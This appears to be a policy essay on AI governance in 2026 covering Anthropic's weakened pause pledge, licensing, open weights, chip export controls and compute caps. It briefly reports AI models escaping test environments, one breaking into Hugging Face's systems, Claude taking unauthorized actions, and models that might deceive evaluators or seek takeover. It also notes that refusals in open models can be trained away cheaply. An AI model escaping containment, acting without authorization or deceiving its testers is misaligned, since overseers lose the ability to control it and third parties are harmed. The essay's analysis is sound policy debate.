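The day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nate Soares, whose institute wants an indefinite ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon,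 who wants AI development to go faster. Both distrust Anthropic, but they would not agree on what should replace its strategy.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### The changed promise to stop

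The statement also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The most important of these is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, was the kind of conditional commitment that Karnofsky supported. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require.

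Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026, and The Straits Times reported that the company had removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. The general pledge is gone, but a narrower one remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an essay on how the policy might work in a crisis, quotes the appendix as requiring Anthropic, if it has a lead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.

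The company's main argument was that if it paused alone, less cautious developers would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

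People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company on the day of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. But the post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the post was much less forgiving, saying that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that outsiders should hold it to account.

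If Anthropic employees repeatedly described the commitment as binding, people who joined, funded or defended the company for that reason have a fair complaint, even though the text allowed revisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

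The change follows from the strategy, because a company that believes it makes the world safer by staying at the front has a reason to break any promise that would make it fall behind. Its promise to stop can then last only as long as its lead, which Amodei puts at a few months at most among American companies. Such a stop resembles the surgical pause and, like it, would be too short if alignment takes years. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it will still slow down somewhat without being obliged to, but rivals and governments cannot plan around a choice that the company is free to reverse.

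### Whether such a company lowers the total risk

RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic with illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

His numbers leave out the effect of Anthropic's presence on everyone's speed. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%, compared with 60% if it did not exist. But if its presence also speeds up the whole race, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 7 percentage points, the world is worse off. If Anthropic's example raises the chance of a good outcome when a rival wins from 60% to 65%, the threshold rises to 10 points. A supporter and a critic could agree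 on how to do this calculation and still reach opposite conclusions, because nobody has measured any of the numbers.

A participant in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* doubts that it matters much which developer leads. The participant argues that if a clever enough AI can solve alignment, whoever leads will use one to do so, since even a bad developer wants to keep control, and that if the problem is very hard, Anthropic will fail too. This argument leaves out deliberate misuse and the cases in between, where a solution exists but takes care and patience to apply. But it shows that the case for a careful leader is strongest if alignment is moderately difficult.

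Records from rival companies could narrow the disagreement by showing whether they adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had it, and whether they kept to it once it became expensive. The order of events alone can't establish Anthropic's influence. Amodei notes that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators (independent assessors with employee-like access), the White House came to advocate similar steps. But models from several companies had escaped from their test environments that summer, so officials had other reasons to want better oversight.

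The events of August fit the theory even less well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also slowed parts of its development and testing after the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Frightening incidents may therefore have done more than Anthropic's example to slow either company. OpenAI was training a significantly more powerful model by the end of the month.

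Judging the case also requires evidence about the harm that safety-focused companies may do by working at the frontier. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. To judge the effect on the whole industry, researchers would also have to know whether rivals release their own models sooner when Anthropic releases one. Accident counts are hard to compare between companies, because a company that examines its models more closely will probably find and report more accidents.

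Even with good records, no one could be sure how a world without Anthropic would compare with this one. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might have lost every argument while helping it build better models. OpenAI would have had one fewer strong competitor and perhaps less reason to hurry, but investors might have put the same money into a company that cared less about safety.

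## The case for licensing, and the case for open weights

A careful company can slow down, but it can't make its rivals do the same, and it can drop its promises when those rivals pull ahead. Supporters of licensing want to make caution a legal duty, enforced by a public authority that could withdraw its permission if a model proved dangerous.

A developer can withdraw a model only if it has kept control of the weights. People use a closed model through the company's computers, so the company can watch for abuse, change the model or switch it off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a permanent copy. Supporters of open weights know this, and they concede in their main open letter that the risks are real. They think the world is safer if many people can examine and run the technology than if it depends on a few companies and the officials who supervise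 them.

### The comparison with aircraft

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs. A modern economy needs all of these, but they can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He proposed that the United States regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

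He had been warier of regulation in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. A law written too early might make companies work hard on the wrong precautions. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary policy, and that under a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work. A company can correct its own policy much faster than Congress can correct a law, so Anthropic at first supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety practices.

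By June 2026 he thought the dangers had become clear enough to regulate. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, says the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework released with the essay. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, along with a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator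 with access to the most capable models and the unredacted report would then publish a review saying whether it agreed.

A government agency could step in if the developer had skipped any of this, or if the evaluator had lacked independence, time or access. It could also act if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

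The limit on operations is generous, at ten times the level above which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Even DeepSeek-V3, trained with about three times the treaty's limit, would have been exempt. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that the law might later be based on what a model can do.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed going further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists his principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. The last two principles concern the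 speed of development more than permission. They are a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors and a limit on the industry's pace.

The power over internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, and a check just before release would come too late to prevent that. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of an isolated environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

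The November principles would also require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that these outsiders would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to take them. Embedded evaluators could notice if staff had quietly stopped using a safeguard, which an examiner who tests only the finished model would probably miss.

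The comparison with aircraft is weakest when it comes to testing. Aviation inspectors have long experience of what makes aircraft crash, but AI evaluators have no such record, and Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Even a pass would not reassure people who expect a superintelligent model to deceive its examiners. Amodei allows for this worry. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and that they might then need stricter controls.

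### Who should test the models, and who should block them

Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier developers, though more lightly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks, and must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028.

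Anthropic supported all three laws but wants to go beyond current law in giving governments power to block dangerous models. The existing penalties are also small for the companies they cover. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Anthropic would set fines in proportion to global revenue and raise them for repeat offenders.

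The heads of the frontier companies disagree about who should do the testing. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body funded mostly by the industry. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private watchdog that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being offered in the American market.

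Hassabis argues that industry money could attract first-rate engineers and pay for the computing power that large tests require. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The examiners would depend on money from the companies they examine, which is the plan's obvious weakness. Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but this helps only if they can outvote the industry.

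Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, proposes that competitors review each other's AI models. He doubts that an official without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is fit for release. He says rivals could find a new model's problems if given a week or two with it, and would have "an incentive to keep the others honest". They would also have an incentive to delay a better product, or to review each other leniently in return for the same treatment. Musk is probably right that reviewers need technical expertise, but a regulator could hire engineers instead of involving competitors.

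| Proposal | Who would examine models | Who could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, or a government agency | The agency, directly or by going to court |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first, but later a model would have to pass to enter the American market |
| Obernolte-Trahan bill | Private verifiers licensed by the government | A court, at the request of a state or federal attorney general |
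| Musk's suggestion | Rival companies | Nobody, though rivals could point out problems |

The bill in the table comes from two members of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, explains that the bill relies on private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. The verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to a federal AI centre at least twice a year.

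These proposals differ most over the power to block a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power from the first day, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, gives its evaluator no such power, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would let the government ask a court to halt a model's development as well as its use.

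Anthropic's framework also offers lawmakers ways to limit the regulator, such as requiring it to go to court for every penalty or forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, officials could not act against a model they thought was dangerous if a qualified evaluator had called it safe. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Without such a rule, the regulator might rarely block the models that most need blocking.

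Lawmakers must also decide how much harm a model has to threaten before it can be blocked. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would allow blocking only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high threshold leaves less room for political abuse. But if a model deceives its testers, an evaluator may find it hard to show that it will cause harm on that scale, even if the deception is a bad sign.

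### The recall of June 2026

The American government has already forced a recall of closed models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The company switched the models off for everyone late that day.

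The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered the flaws minor and said other companies' models had them too. Some observers suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February. The Commerce Department later withdrew the controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

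The episode shows that a recall of closed models can work within hours. It also gives people good reason to fear the power to order one. Supporters of licensing can answer that a statute would be better than a secret letter. Anthropic's framework calls for the same standards for equally capable models and a fast appeal to the courts. But a business that had built its products on Fable 5 lost the model overnight, through no fault of its own, while a copy on its own computers would have kept working.

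### The case for open weights

In July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the government not to restrict open models. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. He found the signatories' concern about government limits reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

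The letter concedes that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that people can modify the model in ways that are hard to trace or undo. But the signatories do not think closed models are safe by default, because intruders can steal them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. The letter compares this with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a flaw.

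The case for open weights is strong for alignment research. Researchers who want to know why a model lied need to look at the numbers inside it, or change some of them and see what happens, and a company that sells only the model's answers does not normally let them. Nobody can yet fully explain how these models reach their decisions, so it would be strange to let only the staff of a few companies try. Embedded evaluators would widen the group somewhat, but only to people a company had let into its offices.

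The comparison with software is less convincing when it comes to fixing flaws. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix, and most users install it because the flaw threatens them. But a flaw in a downloaded model often threatens people other than the user, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to replace a compliant model with one that refuses.

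The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made this case to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models had attacked his company. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports his view that the danger lies in asymmetry, and that closed models had failed to defend Hugging Face. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in. The example supports Delangue's point about defence, and it also shows that keeping a model's weights private does not keep the model under control.

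Finally, the signatories worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies can run the best models, those companies can decide who uses them and at what price, and a failure at one of them affects everyone who relies on it. Amodei shares part of this fear. He writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and he wants each to check the other. Supporters of open weights would add a third check, the public's ability to run a model that neither controls.

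That check is weaker than it looks, because the public would also need the chips. Someone who can afford to run only one slow copy of a downloaded frontier model can do little with it compared with a large company that runs thousands. The signatories seem aware of this, since they ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. Publishing weights spreads the ability to study and adapt a model much more evenly than the ability to use it on a large scale.

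### What happens after a model is downloaded

A company can train a closed model to refuse dangerous requests and also screen those requests with misuse classifiers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers, and can often undo the refusals with a little more training.

This costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a report on Chinese open-weight models published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The estimate was for a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A federal standards agency had called it the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks to date, and an American developer had found that it could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer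 may compete with Zhipu, and the committees' Republican chairmen are openly hostile to Chinese AI. But the open letter does not contradict them on this point, since it admits that modified models are hard to trace or reverse.

The five-month gap is close to other estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a task takes a skilled human. It doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. They may not continue, because some open developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, which makes it hard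 to overtake them.

Open models trail closed ones by four or five months, which limits what licensing can achieve by itself. If a regulator keeps a dangerous closed model off the market, people may be able to download an equally capable open one within that time. The delay still gives defenders time to repair software, but they need to know that the danger is coming. A law that covered only closed models would leave a larger gap, because it wouldn't restrict open ones.

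The chairmen also describe an attack that may show what comes next. Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from DeepSeek. A closed model might have worked just as well, but its owner could have cut off the attacker's account.

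The chairmen object to American dependence on China and do not want to end open release. Much of the report is about companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash that use Chinese models because the models are cheap and work well. Its 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An American open-weight model as capable as Zhipu's would raise the same problem of removable safeguards.

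Amodei had argued in July that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones planning attacks. In a position Anthropic published during the dispute over the letter, he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He would require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo the same tests, and he says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. An American regulator can keep a model out of American products, but it can't stop someone abroad from downloading one that a Chinese company has published. Licensing open-weight models would therefore need an international agreement, much as a pause would.

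Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with the emergency programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

The balance probably differs by danger. A software company that learns of a flaw can often repair it within days, so giving defenders a strong model may be worth the risk of giving it to attackers too, but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. A person could therefore accept open release of a model good at hacking and oppose it for one good at designing viruses. Evaluators can test the two abilities separately, although a general model that improves at one may well improve at the other.

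### Whether liability and markets are enough

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the heads of Meta and Nvidia, see no need for a new regulator and resist a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg says every AI company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. Huang says companies should move at a pace that lets them release something the market will appreciate, and that market forces make new laws unnecessary.

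Liability has one advantage over licensing. A regulator has to decide in advance which dangers to test for, and Amodei's experience with his own company's policy shows how easily such a list can miss the important ones. A company that expects to pay for any harm it carelessly causes has a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, or one fiftieth of the harm. Even if the courts worked perfectly, the company would have far too little reason to avoid the risk. The courts also couldn't make a company pay for a disaster in which AI killed everyone.

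Markets have a different problem, because customers mostly reward products that work well for them, and the harm may fall on someone else. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its models in July. With open weights, it may also be hard to hold anyone responsible, because the person who removed the safeguards may be impossible to trace.

In his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that regulation should add to liability without weakening it. A company that complied with the rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Amodei's other argument against relying on companies is that a single reckless one can put the public at risk, even if the rest behave well. Zuckerberg's position requires every frontier company to respond sensibly to its incentives, and the damage from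 one mistake could be permanent.

### Whether licensing protects the leading companies

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would shut out cheaper competitors. The charge spread in July 2026 after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's success prompted the industry's campaign for open weights, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Google and OpenAI then signed the campaign's letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depend on.

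Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which was not his goal. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support him to some extent, since Anthropic could have set them much lower if it had wanted to burden small competitors. A startup that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research would be exempt, however capable its models. For a company above those thresholds, the cost of a few reports and an evaluator is modest.

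The exemption, though, would let a well-run startup publish a dangerous model without having to test it. Hassabis would close this gap by using test scores to define a frontier model, whatever the size or nationality of its developer. But the rules would then also apply to the small companies that the critics want to protect.

The critics' objection to the tests is stronger. A rule that applies equally to open and closed models can still be much harder for open ones to satisfy. Anthropic's framework would let a company count its working safeguards when evaluators judge the risk. A closed model with dangerous abilities could therefore pass if its developer added good filters, but an equally capable open model could not if anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Above some level of ability, applying the same tests to both would amount to a ban on publishing weights,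 and customers who needed the most capable models would have to rent them from closed companies such as Anthropic.

This would happen even if Amodei's motives were entirely good. The commercial damage might be smaller than the critics fear. The letter itself recommends that businesses keep frontier models for difficult problems and run smaller, specialised ones for everything else. Most of those smaller models would still be legal to publish. The loss would be greater for researchers who want to study the most capable systems, and for people who worry more about power than about price.

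The open-weights side also has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’* (Yildirim, 2026). Nearly everyone who argues publicly about open weights stands to gain or lose from the outcome, which is a good reason to judge the arguments without much regard to who makes them.

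Better training methods might reduce the conflict. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he considers a promising way to make open models safer. If a developer could leave a dangerous ability out of the published version, and nobody could cheaply put it back, a regulator could license the release. Evaluators would have to test this by trying to restore the ability with at least as much money and skill as a serious attacker.

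## The case for limiting compute and the pace of AI research

An American regulator can't inspect a model that a Chinese company trains in China. But every frontier developer needs advanced chips, which governments can control much more easily than ideas such as better algorithms, which can be emailed across a border. Inspectors can count chips and see where they are. A frontier model needs so many chips that few organisations can afford to train one, and the chips come from a small number of suppliers, such as TSMC.

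Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that talent, capital, energy and data all matter in the competition between the United States and China, but that compute will probably be decisive. China's best AI chips are much less capable than American ones and are falling further behind, which Feith attributes largely to export controls.

Governments use export controls to deny chips to a rival and keep it behind. They could also use their power over chips to agree on a mutual cap, which would slow everyone but needs the rival's consent. The two policies conflict, because a country that is deliberately held back has good reason to suspect any limit its rival proposes.

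### Export controls and a deal with China

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI. In November, he described this as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

China could see a limit on research compute as a request to accept second place. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*), so if both countries spent the same share of their compute on research, the Americans would still have about nine times as much for it. In July, Beijing denounced three pending American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

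One reply is that the controls give the United States time and bargaining power. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months. But because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms, it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

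Parrack thinks America's advantage in compute matters more than a lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. The argument is weaker if the export controls fail, or if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

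The United States could bargain with the controls by offering to ease them if China accepted inspections and a cap. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies on a similar incentive, since countries that stayed out would lose access to chips. But the offer has value only if China trusts the United States to keep its side of the bargain. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the offer will lose value as that industry improves.

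The controls have not prevented all cooperation. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded. But neither side gives up much by having a hotline, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a cap.

### The three chip bills

Congress is considering three bills that would tighten the controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what they would do.

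The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The US government now allows some sales of the H200, which is one generation older. The bill would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

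The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules with it. Negotiators have replaced a proposed ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year. The Dutch government says the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry, as Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

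House and Senate leaders have agreed to put all three bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the bills needed no other lawmaker's approval to be included. Congress has not yet voted on the final text.

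Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that a national-security scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang has helped to revive measures to limit chip sales. It quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who thinks President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. The head of an advocacy group thinks there is up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass.

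Amodei and Mowshowitz support all three bills, and so do politicians whose main concern is competition with China. This broad support probably helps explain why the bills are closer to passing than any law to slow American AI companies. Location tracking could also help enforce a later treaty, because inspectors would need to know where the chips were. The sales bans are harder to reconcile with a treaty, although an 18-month ban would leave room for a later deal.

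### A cap on research compute

Export controls don't slow the American companies at the frontier. Many people in Washington and San Francisco now like the idea of pacing those companies, but Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what that would mean in practice. Supporters of pacing disagree about whether to limit research compute, require proof of safety, or make companies wait before using new models in research.

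A cap on research compute would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. Under a cap of 20%, capability research would fall to 19% and customers would get 51%, so the company could sell more of its services while its capability research slowed.

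To enforce the cap, the company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how much computing it used. Reviewers, with help from AI, would count a job as capability research if it made models more capable at all, even as a side effect. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

A company could cheat by labelling capability research as safety work or by running experiments on someone else's chips. It could train new models on its customers' conversations, or produce large amounts of training data before the cap began. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of the company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%.

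The AI Futures Project proposes another way to discourage companies from labeling capability research as safety research, which is to make them publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might also keep their best methods out of their safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make that research less useful.

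A percentage cap also lets research grow whenever a company buys more chips. If the company's compute doubled every year, a 15% cap would allow as much research compute after two years as a 60% share allows today. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed limit instead, such as 10% of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

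Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to suggest that if computing for safety work is already being taken from customers, also cutting capability research may reduce risk only slightly more. A regulator in the model can take the extra computing from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% under full-speed development to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at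 most one more percentage point.

In Gan's model, the regulator can reduce service to customers and delay new capabilities only to a limited extent. Gan also assumes that more computing for safety research produces knowledge that makes AI safer. People who expect alignment to take decades regardless of the computing budget will doubt this but still want the extra time.

### Blocking models that lack a safety case

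A safety case is a company's argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under safety-case-based pacing, independent auditors would judge the argument. If they found it unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had answered their concerns. Amodei prefers a version of this to caps on research compute. He would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

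This approach slows a company only when its models are dangerous. The AI Futures Project argues that a fixed cap causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, although delay is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and researchers can use better models to study alignment. Safety cases also reward developers for choosing safer but more expensive methods. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its aims on to its successor would have a strong reason to stop using it and fix the problem.

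The project would eventually like independent assessors to estimate each company's risk and keep it below a limit, for example 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and a half, the total chance of an AI takeover would be about 42%. The project considers this enormously high but better than its example of a 75% risk at full speed. For comparison, it cites an FAA limit of one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight hours.

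Westover, writing for the same project, thinks safety cases are the wrong tool for now because nobody knows how to show that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. A company could get around the system without breaking any rule by submitting a long, complicated argument, which the auditors might approve because they had no agreed standard for rejecting it. They might also treat some companies more leniently than others.

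Westover also objects that this kind of pacing may begin too late. A company should find out how well it can slow down before it urgently needs to. It can create danger even before it uses a risky model, because an intruder may steal its algorithms and build the model elsewhere. A promise to stop later also does little to convince rivals, who can see whether a company is slowing down today.

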